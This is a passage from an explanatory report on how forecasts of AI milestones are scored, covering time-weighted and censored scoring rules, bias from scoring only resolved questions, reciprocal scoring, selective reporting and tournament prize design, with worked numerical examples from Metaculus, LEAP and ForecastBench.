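Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, take a different approach and give later forecasts more weight. Forecasting usually gets easier as news accumulates, so they regard a late error as a sign of less skill than an early one. Their preferred version, the linear time-weighted Brier score, is

Σ t × Bₜ / Σ t,

where t is the number of the day and Bₜ is the Brier score on that day. They use the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. On a yes-or-no question, a day without a forecast gets 0.5, the same as a forecast of 50%.

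In Metaculus's five-day example, the daily scores are 0.50, 0.72, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.08. Their plain average is 0.33. The linear weights lower it to 0.24, because the good forecast on day 5 counts five times as much as the missing forecast on day 1.

Under this score, a forecaster who starts out wrong and ends up right beats one who does the reverse, which seems an odd way to reward foresight. Schuler and colleagues argue that a forecaster who was right early and then switched to a wrong answer was probably lucky at first. They accept that early forecasts may be more useful for decisions, but argue that lucky ones won't be consistently useful.

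Schuler and colleagues tested the idea on simulated forecasters of known skill. In each run, 200 people forecast ten questions over 90 days. Scores that took account of timing tracked skill better than an ordinary Brier score averaged over only the days with a forecast. But the simulation assumed that skilled people tend to start forecasting earlier. When the researchers removed the links between skill and the forecasters' other traits, including how long they waited to start, that advantage disappeared.

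They then applied the scores to the Good Judgment Project's data from 2011 to 2015, with 414,168 scores from 9,694 forecasters on 498 questions. The choice of score changed some conclusions. Training in probability and working in teams were associated with slightly better ordinary Brier scores, but made no detectable difference to the scores that accounted for timing.

The linear version gave teams of superforecasters the largest lead, which Schuler and colleagues count in its favour. On the scale of their regressions, the lead was 0.56 with the ordinary Brier score, 0.78 with equal weights and a score of 0.5 for days without a forecast, and 0.85 with the linear weights. About three quarters of the increase therefore came from penalising missing days, and the rest from giving later days more weight. Superforecasters may be more active than other people, which would help them under any score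 that penalises missing days.

Schuler and colleagues prove that their score is strictly proper, but the proof needs weights that don't depend on the outcome. Their formula divides by the total weight of the days on which people could forecast the question. If an early yes cuts that total short, the old problem returns in a worse form. In the two-day example, day one has all the weight if the event happens then and only a third otherwise. The part of the expected score that depends on q is

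0.20(1 − q)² + (0.16/3)(1 − q)² + (0.64/3)q²,

and the best report is 54%, compared with 47% under equal weights. Keeping the weights at one third and two thirds whatever happens, with zero for day two after an early yes, brings the best report back to 36%.

### Which score for long AI questions?

For long-running AI questions, spot scores on dates announced in advance seem best. Governments and companies need forecasts years before a milestone, and a spot score measures how good those forecasts were. It also gives full credit for foreseeing an early breakthrough and allows an equal comparison of everyone who had a forecast standing on the chosen date.

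Linear weights work poorly for these questions. On a three-year question with monthly weights, the last year would have 55% of the weight and the first year 12%. If the milestone came after three months and the platform kept the weights fixed, those months would have less than 1% of the weight. The median question in the Good Judgment data was open for 83 days, so late forecasts there were fairly close in time to early ones. Time-weighted scores could help pick skilled forecasters from a record of many such short questions.

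A tournament that wants people to keep their forecasts up to date should use a time average with truncation, because that gives forecasters a reason to react to news on any day. It could also publish the spot scores.

No scoring rule helps if forecasters stop caring about their scores before the question closes. Sempere and Lawsen quote a highly ranked user of CSET-Foretell on whether the US government would bring an antitrust case against Apple, Amazon or Facebook within four years. The user wrote that a yes could bring a lot of points soon, but a no would come so late that "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then". In the two-day example with fixed weights, someone who cared only half as much about the score after a no would do best to report 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.32), or 53%, instead of 36%. A question about AI in 2040 would take so long to resolve as a no that organisers would do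 well to add questions with deadlines a year or two away.

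## Can a timeline forecast be scored before the event has happened?

Scorers can work out part of a forecast's score years before its milestone arrives. If the milestone hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, everyone who expected it by then scores slightly worse. The arrival date is then right-censored, meaning we know only that it falls after 2026.

Taggart and colleagues show how to score forecasts against such an outcome. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, put the principle simply: censor the forecast in the same way as the data, then score it. Call the scoring date τ. The forecast stays as it is for every date before τ, and all the probability after τ goes into a single category called "later". The outcome is either an exact date before τ or "later". If the forecast has density f and cumulative probability F, the log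 score becomes

- ln f(t) if the event happened at a time t before τ
- ln(1 − F(τ)) if it hasn't happened yet.

The CRPS keeps its usual form but stops at τ:

CRPS up to τ = ∫₀^τ (F(s) − 1{s ≥ t})² ds.

If the event hasn't happened by τ, the second term is zero throughout and only F(s)² remains. Stopping at τ also keeps the score finite for forecasters who give some probability to "never".

Both rules are "locally proper", which means forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their true beliefs about the dates before τ. How they spread the remaining probability does not affect the score.

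### A score at the end of 2026

Suppose two people made forecasts on 1 January 2025 about the same AI milestone. One gave it a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, and the other gave it 5%. If it hasn't arrived by then, their log scores are ln 0.70 = −0.36 and ln 0.95 = −0.05.

The 5% forecaster leads by 0.31, which is weak evidence, because the non-arrival was 0.95 / 0.70 = 1.36 times as likely under that forecast as under the 30% one. A reader who had thought the two forecasts equally credible should now favour the 5% forecast by about 58 to 42. If both cumulative probabilities rose evenly over the two years, the CRPS up to the end of 2026 is 0.06 years for the 30% forecaster and 0.002 years for the 5% forecaster.

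Until the milestone arrives, whoever gave the lowest probability of it arriving by now has the best log score. Someone who said it would never arrive has a perfect score of 0. The rule is still fair, because the forecaster who expected an earlier arrival risked a small loss in score for a chance of a larger gain. Had the milestone arrived during those two years, the 30% forecaster would have led by ln 6, or 1.79, because they put six times the density on every date in that period.

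The scores at the end of 2026 would be the same if the 5% forecaster had put the other 95% on 2027 or on the 22nd century. The log score separates this unknown part neatly. For an event at a later time t,

ln f(t) = ln(1 − F(τ)) + ln[f(t) / (1 − F(τ))].

The first term is the interim score. The second is the score of the remaining forecast, after rescaling it to allow for the event not having happened by τ. Suppose the milestone arrives in mid-2028, when the 30% forecaster had a density of 0.20 per year and the 5% forecaster had 0.06:

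| | Up to the end of 2026 | After 2026 | Final log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% forecaster | −0.36 | −1.25 | −1.61 |
| 5% forecaster | −0.05 | −2.76 | −2.81 |

The forecaster who was behind at the end of 2026 finishes well ahead.

Such reversals can also happen over thousands of outcomes. In the simulation of product lifetimes, Omar overestimated the last part of each lifetime, while Muli was calibrated but had less information. When Taggart and colleagues computed the CRPS only up to six months, Omar scored 0.380 and Muli 0.440 (lower is better). At twelve months, Muli scored 0.920 and Omar 0.943. Hannah, who had the best forecasts, came first both times.

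Scoring unfinished outcomes works best when there are many of them. Taggart and colleagues compared two systems that forecast when rivers in an Australian catchment would first exceed certain flood levels. In more than 81% of 665 forecast runs, the river didn't reach even the minor flood level within the seven-day limit. The systems' CRPS values, 3.3 and 3.7 hours, still differed by a statistically significant amount. A question about when AGI will arrive has only one unfinished outcome, so its interim score is more like the score for a single flood forecast than the result of the whole comparison.

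Scorers should fix τ in advance, or at least choose it for reasons unrelated to the event. Jonkers and colleagues extend the method to cases where observation stops at a random time. They assume that, given what is known about each case, the stopping time is independent of when the event happens. This might hold if an AI benchmark ends because its maintainers run out of money, but it would not hold if they retire the benchmark because AI systems are about to reach the top score.

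When observation stops at a random time, the log score keeps the same formula, but the CRPS needs an estimate of how long observation would have continued if the event hadn't happened. This estimate must not come from the forecast being scored. In experiments by Jonkers and colleagues, methods that broke this condition sometimes ranked a worse forecast above the correct one.

### Quantiles can be scored, but a mean can't

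A quantile can also have an interim score. The scorer moves any forecast or outcome later than τ back to τ, then applies the ordinary quantile score. If the event hasn't happened, an α quantile at date q scores

2α × (τ − q) if q is before τ, and 0 otherwise.

Metaculus's 2023 median for weakly general AI was January 2026. On 1 July 2026, with the question still open, that median would have scored an error of about half a year. Medians of August 2026 and 2090 would both have scored zero, because neither date had passed.

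Scoring forecasts early can leave little to compare. In the simulation, Lucy knew less than Muli, but when scoring stopped at six months, both forecasters' 90% quantiles fell after the cutoff in about 97% of cases. Taggart and colleagues found no significant difference between the two over 10,000 lifetimes and needed 500,000 to detect Muli's advantage.

No interim score can reward honest reports of a mean. Suppose the scoring date is ten years away, and two people agree that there is a 90% chance of the event happening within four years, with every date in that period equally likely. They disagree about the other 10%:

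| | Where the last 10% goes | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Year 12 | 2.2 years | 3.0 years |
| Second person | Year 60 | 2.2 years | 7.8 years |

By year ten, a scorer will know either the exact date or that the event hasn't happened. The two people give the same probabilities to every outcome the scorer could see by then, so under any scoring formula, a given report has the same expected score under both people's beliefs. If 3.0 is the best report for the first person, it is also the best for the second, whose true mean is 7.8. No formula can therefore make reporting the true mean the only best choice for both of them.

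A median that falls before τ avoids this problem because it doesn't change when probability beyond τ moves even later. Manifold's "expected" year for AGI is a mean, so anyone scoring that market early has to use the probabilities behind it.

### Judging only the questions that have resolved

Ignoring open questions and judging forecasters on the milestones that AI has already reached makes good forecasters look too slow.

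Suppose a platform opens many date questions on the same day, and each milestone arrives at a constant rate of 10% per year. The chance that it arrives within t years is 1 − e^(−0.1t), which reaches 50% at 6.9 years. A forecaster who knows the rate gives that median for every question and is perfectly calibrated. The record develops like this:

| Years since the questions opened | Milestones reached | Share of those that came before the median |
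|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 100% |
| 5 | 39% | 100% |
| 10 | 63% | 79% |
| 20 | 86% | 58% |
| 30 | 95% | 53% |

After three years, every milestone in the record arrived earlier than the forecaster's median, with an average wait of 1.4 years. The medians look 5.5 years too late on average, although nothing is wrong with them.

The same mistake rewards forecasters who are too hasty. Suppose a rival believes that the rate is 50% per year, which gives a median of 1.4 years. After three years, their average log scores would be:

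| | Resolved questions only | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated forecaster | −2.45 | −0.86 |
| Hasty rival | −1.41 | −1.48 |

The rival wins easily on the resolved questions. Once the 74% of questions that are still open also count, the calibrated forecaster wins.

Taggart and colleagues show this bias in their simulation. After four months, about 21% of the products had failed. When only those products were scored, Penny, who expected failures too soon, had a better CRPS than Hannah (0.24 months against 0.32). Under this method, forecasters do best by reporting what they would believe if they knew the event would happen before the scoring date. For example, someone who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 would do best in a 2030 review by forecasting as if it were certain to arrive by then.

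A score must include the open questions and treat them the same way as resolved ones. The survival-CRPS, which Avati and colleagues proposed in 2020, stops at τ if the event hasn't happened but otherwise continues through all later dates. Doubt about whether the event will have happened by a date after τ therefore worsens the score only if the event happened by τ, so forecasters do best by claiming that it is certain to happen by just after τ. When Taggart and colleagues applied this score at two months, it also ranked Penny ahead of Hannah.

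A fair check of calibration selects questions by the forecast instead of the outcome. For example, an analyst could take every question where the date by which the forecaster gave the milestone a 25% chance of arriving has passed, and work out what fraction of the milestones arrived by that date. For a calibrated forecaster, it should be about a quarter. People who say that AI milestones keep arriving early may well be right, but to show it they need to count the overdue milestones as well as the ones already reached.

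### Staged deadlines and leading indicators

A platform can get results sooner by asking yes-or-no questions with a series of deadlines, such as whether a milestone will arrive by the end of 2027, 2028 or 2030. Each answer tests only the forecaster's cumulative probability at that deadline. If the platform already has a full curve, these questions add nothing, because the CRPS up to τ covers every deadline so far. They are useful for people who find a curve hard to draw.

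The outcomes for ten yearly deadlines on one milestone all depend on a single date, so they aren't ten separate tests. If the milestone arrives in the sixth year, the first five answers are no and the last five are yes. A forecaster who expected it in the tenth year gets four answers wrong because of one mistaken date. Organisers learn more by asking about several different milestones.

A leading indicator is a quantity that should change before the milestone arrives. In its survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists about METR's "time horizon", the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected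 3.5. On 8 May, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the growth that panelists had expected over eight months had appeared in less than three weeks.

The survey stayed open until 11 May, so anyone who answered in the last few days could have seen the new result. A fair comparison would score those answers separately.

An indicator can also distinguish between people whose long-range forecasts are nearly the same. The conditional medians for AGI were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. For a time horizon of eight hours at 80% success, their medians were 2030 and 2028, while the public's was 2037. The time-horizon question should resolve much sooner than the AGI question.

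A score on an indicator measures only how well people forecast that indicator. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that results on AI benchmarks outpaced most panelists' near-term expectations. This underestimate counts against their AGI dates only to the extent that those dates depended on slower benchmark progress. A panelist may give a late date because they expect trouble with robotics, regulation or costs.

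Panelists could state beforehand how a near-term result would change their AGI forecasts. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 50% chance by 2035 if the time horizon passes eight hours by the end of 2027, and 20% otherwise. Once the result is known, everyone can see which forecast applies and whether the forecaster sticks to it. But nobody can check whether 50% and 20% were good numbers until AGI arrives or 2035 comes.

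### Paying people to predict each other

Waiting for the outcome causes a further problem if the event could make the prize worthless. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of someone who is asked how likely their company is to go bankrupt next quarter and won't be paid if it does. They maximize their expected payment by answering zero, whatever the true risk. Forecasters who think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe have a similar reason not to care how they score if it does.

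Reciprocal scoring pays forecasters without waiting for the outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing experienced forecasters into two independent groups and paying each person more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median. Forecasters who expect the other group to work hard at being accurate then have an incentive to do the same.

Karger and colleagues illustrate the danger of rewarding agreement with three people who forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. A lazy answer is 0, a quick search suggests 100 million, and careful modelling suggests 500 million. If all three give the same answer, nobody gains by changing theirs, even if the answer is 0. The careful answer becomes the only stable one if everyone knows that at least one person always does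 the careful modelling and that everyone who does it reaches the same number.

That last assumption is doubtful for AI timelines, because people who have studied the question for years disagree by decades. Karger and colleagues model a forecaster who cares about accuracy with weight a and about the prize with weight b. With squared penalties for both, the best report is

(a × own estimate + b × expected median of the other group) / (a + b).

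Suppose a forecaster believes AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2035 and expects the other group to say 10%. The forecaster's best report is 25% if the two numbers get equal weight, and 10% if the forecaster cares only about the prize.

Private information causes the same problem. An employee of an AI company who has seen an impressive unreleased model should ignore it if the other group doesn't know about it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But outsiders don't each have an independent chance of finding a company secret, and anyone who finds it still has to convince enough teammates to move the median.

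Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online. Participants gave five quantiles for each of ten questions about COVID-19, the weather, share prices and oil prices, all with answers due on 30 June. One group competed for prizes based on the actual outcomes. A second group competed to match the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, and a control group could win prizes only by lottery.

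The table shows the error of the typical person in each group. Lower is better. Zero is the control group's average, and one unit is its standard deviation:

| | People | Error of the 50% quantile | Error of all five quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

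On the 50% quantile, reciprocal scoring did clearly better than no incentive and did not differ significantly from scoring on outcomes (p = 0.40). Across all five quantiles, it did somewhat worse than scoring on outcomes (p = 0.03). The median time spent on the survey was 44 minutes for the reciprocal scoring group, 41 for the group scored on outcomes and 37 for the control group.

The five-quantile measure adds up the squared distances from each quantile to the outcome. Forecasters would therefore get the best expected result by giving their mean for all five quantiles, which would claim no uncertainty. So the experiment can't show whether reciprocal scoring produces distributions of the right width, and that width matters for timelines.

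Lehmann also points out that participants in the experiment had to match the forecasts of superforecasters, whom they probably thought better informed than themselves and who were competing for prizes based on the actual outcomes. That gave participants a better reason to look for the truth than they would have had if two equal groups had been predicting each other. No comparable panel exists for AGI, because nobody has a long record of forecasting such events.

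Lehmann reviewed more than 25 ways of rewarding answers that nobody can check and concluded that the evidence is too weak to recommend using them yet. In an experiment by Gao and colleagues, people paid for matching each other's reports soon learned to coordinate on false ones, while a group on fixed pay was more truthful. The game was simple and repeated many times, which made it easy to exploit, and telling the truth took no effort.

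Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend reciprocal scoring for long-range scenarios. They argue that even modest gains, limited to a planning horizon of one to five years, would be worthwhile. Reciprocal scoring may be useful for making panelists work harder and explain their reasons. But it measures how well someone predicts other forecasters' answers, so two groups with the same mistaken assumption would both score very well.

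### Letting a later panel decide

For some questions, people may see what happened but disagree about the answer. LEAP handles this in its AGI question by asking when more than half of its panelists will agree that AGI exists. The forecast therefore depends on the technology, how panelists read the definition and who is still on the panel. If AGI arrived in 2040 and most panelists took three years to accept it, the correct answer would be 2043. Panelists could also vote to help their own forecasts, although one vote among 339 experts would rarely matter.

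An earlier LEAP question shows how easily people can misread forecasts of a vote. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each one as the best match. On average, the experts predicted that 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one.

Murphy and colleagues' first release of their results, in November 2025, said that the average expert saw a "23% chance" of the world most closely matching the rapid scenario. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* also presented the figure as experts' odds of rapid progress. But the panelists had forecast a share of votes. After readers objected, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

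The two numbers can be far apart. Let p be the probability that progress is rapid, a the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if it is, and b the share who would choose it if it isn't. The expected share is

pa + (1 − p)b.

An expected share of 23% is compatible with very different beliefs about AI:

| Would choose "rapid" if progress is rapid | Would choose "rapid" if it isn't | Implied probability of rapid progress |
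|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 70% | 20% | 6% |

The original wording was correct only for someone who trusted the panel completely.

The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. If a panelist gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects it to get 90% of the vote if it happens and 10% otherwise, the expected share is 26%. That is the best report under squared error, the score LEAP uses for this question. Under absolute error, the best report would be the median share, 10%. Few panelists are likely to have worked this out in the middle of a long survey. One superforecaster said afterwards that he had misread the question, and nobody knows how many others did, so the corrected wording may not describe what every panelist meant either.

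A vote for the "best match" also doesn't mean the scenario came true. If progress fell short of even the slow scenario, panelists would still have to choose one of the three, and most would presumably choose "slow".

The institute had good reason to ask about votes, because people can count a panel's answers even if they still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI progressed. Asking about the whole panel also separates a forecast from the later verdict of the forecaster, who may stubbornly stick to an earlier view. The mistake was to treat a forecast of the vote as a direct statement about AI.

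LEAP could ask panelists for their own probability of rapid progress and, separately, how likely they think "rapid" is to get the most votes. The institute could score the second answer with the Brier score in 2030, and readers would have each panelist's own forecast without having to guess how much that panelist trusts the others.

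## What stops people from showing only their best forecasts?

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty on every question a forecaster answers, but it has no effect on which questions they answer or which results they show afterwards. Forecasters can skip hard questions and advertise only the contests they did well in. Platforms decide which questions to ask and when to grade the forecasts. Writers who review old forecasts decide whose to look up. Any of these choices can make a record look better or worse without changing the forecasts.

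### Skipping the hard questions

Sempere and Lawsen prove that a forecaster who wants a low average Brier score, and whose average so far is p(1 − p), should skip every question with a probability between p and 1 − p. This holds even if they know the probability exactly. For an event with probability q, an honest report has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q), which is highest at 50% and falls towards 0% and 100%. With p = 0.1, the average so far is 0.09, and the forecaster should skip anything between 10% and 90%. If they have answered 20 questions, one more has this effect:

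| True probability, which the forecaster knows and reports | Expected Brier score | New average |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.048 | 0.088 |
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 30% | 0.210 | 0.096 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.098 |

Any forecast between 30% and 70% will worsen this person's average of 0.09, whatever happens. A forecast of 40%, for example, scores 0.16 at best.

Questions with probabilities near 50% are often the ones people most want help with. In July 2026 the Metaculus crowd gave weakly general AI a 50% chance of arriving by September 2027, and a forecaster protecting a good average score would have done best to skip any question about that deadline.

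*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows how much the mix of questions can affect a forecaster's score. Suppose 50 questions are coin tosses and 50 concern rare events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly, but can only say 50% on the coin tosses, gets an average Brier score of 0.125. Someone who can't tell which rare events will happen, but answers only those questions and says 5% every time, averages 0.0475, which is better because lower Brier scores are better.

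Subtracting the crowd's score only partly discourages selective forecasting if the platform still takes an average. When the crowd says 5% and a forecaster knows that the event won't happen, the forecaster can beat the crowd by only 0.005 on Good Judgment Open's scale. Sempere and Lawsen say that good forecasters there tend to lead by 0.05 or more, so answering this question correctly with certainty would lower their average lead.

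### Totals, zeros and coverage

The simplest remedy is to add up each forecaster's scores. In Metaculus tournaments, a forecaster's rank depends on the sum of their Peer scores, and an unanswered question counts as zero. Forecasters therefore have a reason to answer every question on which they expect to beat the others, even if the outcome is very uncertain.

But a total also rewards people for answering questions they know nothing about, because they can copy the crowd. Suppose two people forecast 20% and 60%, and a third copies their average of 40%:

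| | Average Brier score of the two | Copier's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| It doesn't happen | 0.20 | 0.16 |

The copier is ahead by 0.04 either way. Sempere and Lawsen prove that copying the average forecast never does worse than skipping the question when the platform compares Brier scores this way. They add that copied forecasts make the crowd slower to react to news, since people who copy on many questions rarely update their forecasts.

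Metaculus also wanted a ranking for people who answer only a few questions. It first tried a plain average of Peer scores, but the winners were lucky people who had answered fewer than five questions. It then required at least 30 questions, and the winners were people who had answered between 30 and 40. Metaculus settled on adding imaginary questions with a score of zero to each person's average until everyone had at least 40.

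Metaculus has since changed the rule again. According to its *Medals FAQ*, the ranking now divides a person's total Peer score by their total coverage, and treats any coverage below 30 questions as 30. Someone who scores +80 on each of three questions, with full coverage, gets 240 / 30 = +8.

Dividing by coverage removed a penalty for joining late. Suppose a forecaster has averaged +20 on 40 questions covered in full, then joins another halfway through and again does 20 points better than the others while forecasting. The first half counts as zero, so the score on that question is +10. Dividing the total of 810 points by 41 questions would lower the average to 19.8, but dividing it by the total coverage of 40.5 keeps the average at 20.

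Above the floor, the ranking is an average, so forecasters again have a reason to skip questions. If the same forecaster expects only +5 on the next question, answering it lowers their average to 19.6. Metaculus has considered letting people declare, before their first forecast on a question, that the question won't count towards this ranking. They would still choose which questions count, but could help the public by forecasting on the others without affecting their ranking.

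ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's running test of AI forecasters, is stricter. It lists only models that answer at least 95% of the questions, and it enters a forecast of 50% for each question they skip. Skipping a nearly certain question therefore worsens a model's Brier score on that question by almost 0.25. These rules are reasonable for software that can answer hundreds of questions in an afternoon, but they would deter most human volunteers.

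Metaculus timestamps every forecast and counts all of them, so nobody can drop an old forecast from their score or claim to have predicted something earlier than they did. One person could still run several accounts and show only the best one. Sempere and Lawsen point out that someone could also use fake accounts to enter terrible forecasts, so that their real account looks better by comparison.

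Comparing forecasters also gives them a reason not to share their thinking. A top-ten Metaculus forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that they commented less because "it's better for me not to share", especially in tournaments with prizes. The organisers of a $50,000 tournament on AI progress eventually required at least three comments from each participant.

### Hiding the crowd's forecast

Copying other forecasters used to pay well on Metaculus. Metaculus (2022) calculated that a bot repeating the median forecast on every question would have come first in its Trade Signal Tournament and won about 15% of the prize money. If the bot's owner had shared it with ten friends, their bots would almost certainly have won most of the money.

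Metaculus therefore began hiding the median for a period at the start of tournament questions. It could also count only the hidden period towards coverage, which at that time affected the prize. A bot that waited for the median to appear would then win nothing. Another bot could forecast 50% during the hidden period and copy the median afterwards. In tests on two past tournaments, hiding the median for 20–30% of the time each question was open was enough to push that bot into the bottom half of the rankings.

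Metaculus could guard against copying even better by hiding the median for the whole question, but the public would then have no forecast to read. In 2023 it usually hid the median for two or three days on questions outside tournaments. Three days is 0.3% of a three-year AI question, so a forecaster can earn almost all of a time-averaged score by copying the median. A spot score taken just before Metaculus reveals the median is a much better sign of independent judgment.

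Where forecasters can see a crowd forecast, a published ranking should include the score for copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates this score for the half of ForecastBench's questions that come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Most entrants see a recent market price or crowd forecast with each of these questions. On an index where higher is better, submitting that number unchanged would have scored 70.9 in August 2026, and three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard were at or below that level. Superforecasters scored 75.6. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the number and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better by copying it.

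### Prizes for the top places

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) explain that proper scoring rules no longer encourage honest forecasts when only the best scorer gets a prize. A forecaster who wants to win may not be trying to get the best expected score.

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) works out the best strategies for a contest with two people and one question. Suppose one person knows that the event has a 30% chance and the other has no information. The uninformed person should say 0% or 100% at random, because an extreme guess at least has a chance of winning. Against that strategy, an honest 30% wins half the time and a report of 0% wins 60% of the time, so the informed person should also give a forecast they don't believe.

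Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question tournament in which 31 people forecast quantities and the top three won. One player knew the true distribution for every question. This player reached the top three 13.5% of the time by reporting honestly, not much more than the 9.7% expected from luck alone. Distorting the forecast on one question raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. Distorting one forecast helped much less when the tournament had more than about ten questions.

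A forecaster who is far ahead has the opposite temptation, to move towards their rivals' forecasts. Suppose someone knows that each of many independent events has a 10% chance, while all their rivals say 50%. Honest reports win if fewer than 30% of the events happen. Reports of 30% win if fewer than 40% happen, so they are safer for the leader. Monroe and colleagues prove that this advantage doesn't disappear as the number of questions grows. It becomes tiny, because the honest forecaster would almost certainly win anyway, but a leader who acted on it would publish probabilities 20 points too high.

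Metaculus's usual answer is to spread the money more widely. Since March 2024, each person's share of the prize pool has been proportional to the square of their total Peer score, and people with negative totals get nothing. Sylvain, in *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*, gives an example with five forecasters, 30 questions and $1,000:

| | Total Peer score | Squared | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
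| Excellent forecaster | 1,200 | 1,440,000 | $762 |
| Equally good, joined halfway | 600 | 360,000 | $190 |
| Good forecaster | 300 | 90,000 | $48 |
| Two poor forecasters | −600 and −1,500 | 0 | $0 |

Because prizes depend on the square of the total score, a forecaster who joins halfway or answers only half the questions halves their total and gets about a quarter of the prize. Without the square, prizes would have been spread very evenly. Sylvain found that in past tournaments the new rule would have given, on average, 21% of the money to the winner and 73% to the top ten. The previous rule had given the winner 41%, and more than 90% in some tournaments.

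Squaring still rewards gambling a little, because the expected square of a total is the square of its mean plus its variance. If a forecaster averages +10 per question with a standard deviation of 50, and we ignore the rule about negative totals, variance makes up 71% of the expected square with 10 questions, 20% with 100 and 2% with 1,000. This is why Metaculus calls the squaring rule "essentially proper" only for tournaments with enough independent questions.

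AI questions are often far from independent. If ten questions about the same breakthrough always had the same answer, they would add as much variance to a forecaster's total score as 100 independent ones, and one lucky guess could decide the tournament. Metaculus gives closely related questions less weight for this reason. With a weight of one tenth each, those ten would count as a single question. Forecasters then have less reason to work on each one, which is acceptable if they all need the same research.

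Not every contest on the site follows these rules. The ACX 2024 Predictions Contest paid $2,500 to the top five places only, and Metaculus noted that its other prizes are in line with proper scoring rules. Sempere and Lawsen suggest a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets, so that any improvement in score raises a forecaster's chance of winning. The organisers would have to choose the number of tickets carefully, since too small a reward for good forecasts would discourage effort and too large a reward would encourage gambling again.

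A lottery can't help if people care more about their rank than about the money. Someone of average skill who enters ten independent contests, each with 31 players, has a 64% chance of reaching the top three at least once. They can mention that result and leave out the other nine. A claim to have won a forecasting contest therefore means little without the number of contests entered.

### What the platforms choose

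Platforms also choose how to present their records. For questions resolved by mid-March 2023, Metaculus's track-record page gave the Community Prediction an average Brier score of 0.092 at resolution and 0.126 over each question's lifetime. By default, the page showed the lower, more flattering figure.

Both figures are correct, but one scores the final forecast and the other averages the score over the question's lifetime. Suppose the crowd says 50% for 90 days and then, after a news report, 95% for the last ten, and the answer is yes. The Brier score is 0.0025 at resolution and 0.225 over the lifetime. The score at resolution shows that the crowd updated its forecast after the news report. People planning for AI years ahead need the earlier forecasts, and in 2023 Metaculus had only eight questions on which it could score a forecast made five years before resolution.

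Scoring forecasts made a fixed time before resolution leaves out questions that resolve early. If a three-year question resolves as yes after six months, it has no forecast from a year before resolution, so it drops out of a table of "forecasts one year ahead". Leaving out early breakthroughs tilts the table towards questions on which little happened. Scoring forecasts at a fixed time after the question opens avoids this. Metaculus has suggested ranking people on their forecasts a tenth of the way through a question's life, which works if "life" means the planned duration.

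Scores also depend on which questions count as AI questions. In 2023, the Metaculus Prediction, the platform's more elaborate combined forecast, had a Brier score of 0.168 on questions in the "artificial intelligence" category and 0.149 in "AI and machine learning". Metaculus also reported a score of 0.146 for the forecasts its current algorithm would have made on the first set. That figure may help people improve the algorithm, but nobody could have acted on those forecasts because the algorithm didn't exist at the time. *Exploring Metaculus’s AI Track Record*, the platform's 2023 study, did however include every resolved question in any of several named categories, which is a rule others can repeat.

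Platforms can also annul a question, which means closing it without an answer, usually because the criteria turned out to be unclear. This is harmless if it happens at random. But suppose forecasters give AI a 30% chance of mastering each of 20 benchmarks, and it masters ten. Their average Brier score is 0.29. If the maintainers retire five of the mastered benchmarks before publishing final results, and the platform annuls those questions, the average improves to 0.22. The forecasts were much too low, but they now look better than always saying 50%, which scores 0.25.

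Even fixed forecasts on fixed questions can have a published score that moves. Dominus found that the superforecasters' index on ForecastBench's market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made all their forecasts in July 2024. The index is

100 × (1 − √(C + d)),

where d is how much worse a forecaster's Brier score was than the market's on the same questions, and C is the market's average Brier score on all the market questions. For the superforecasters, d stayed at −0.0173. C rose from 0.056 to 0.077 as harder questions resolved, which lowered the index by 4.7 points. A reader comparing the April figure for people with the August figure for a new AI model would be using two different scales.

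### Two opposite verdicts on AI forecasts

Writers who review AI forecasts after the event have the most freedom to choose which ones to include, and two reviews from autumn 2026 seem to contradict each other. The 4 September issue of AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counted only one of five settled predictions as true. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that almost everyone had expected too little progress over the previous 18 months.

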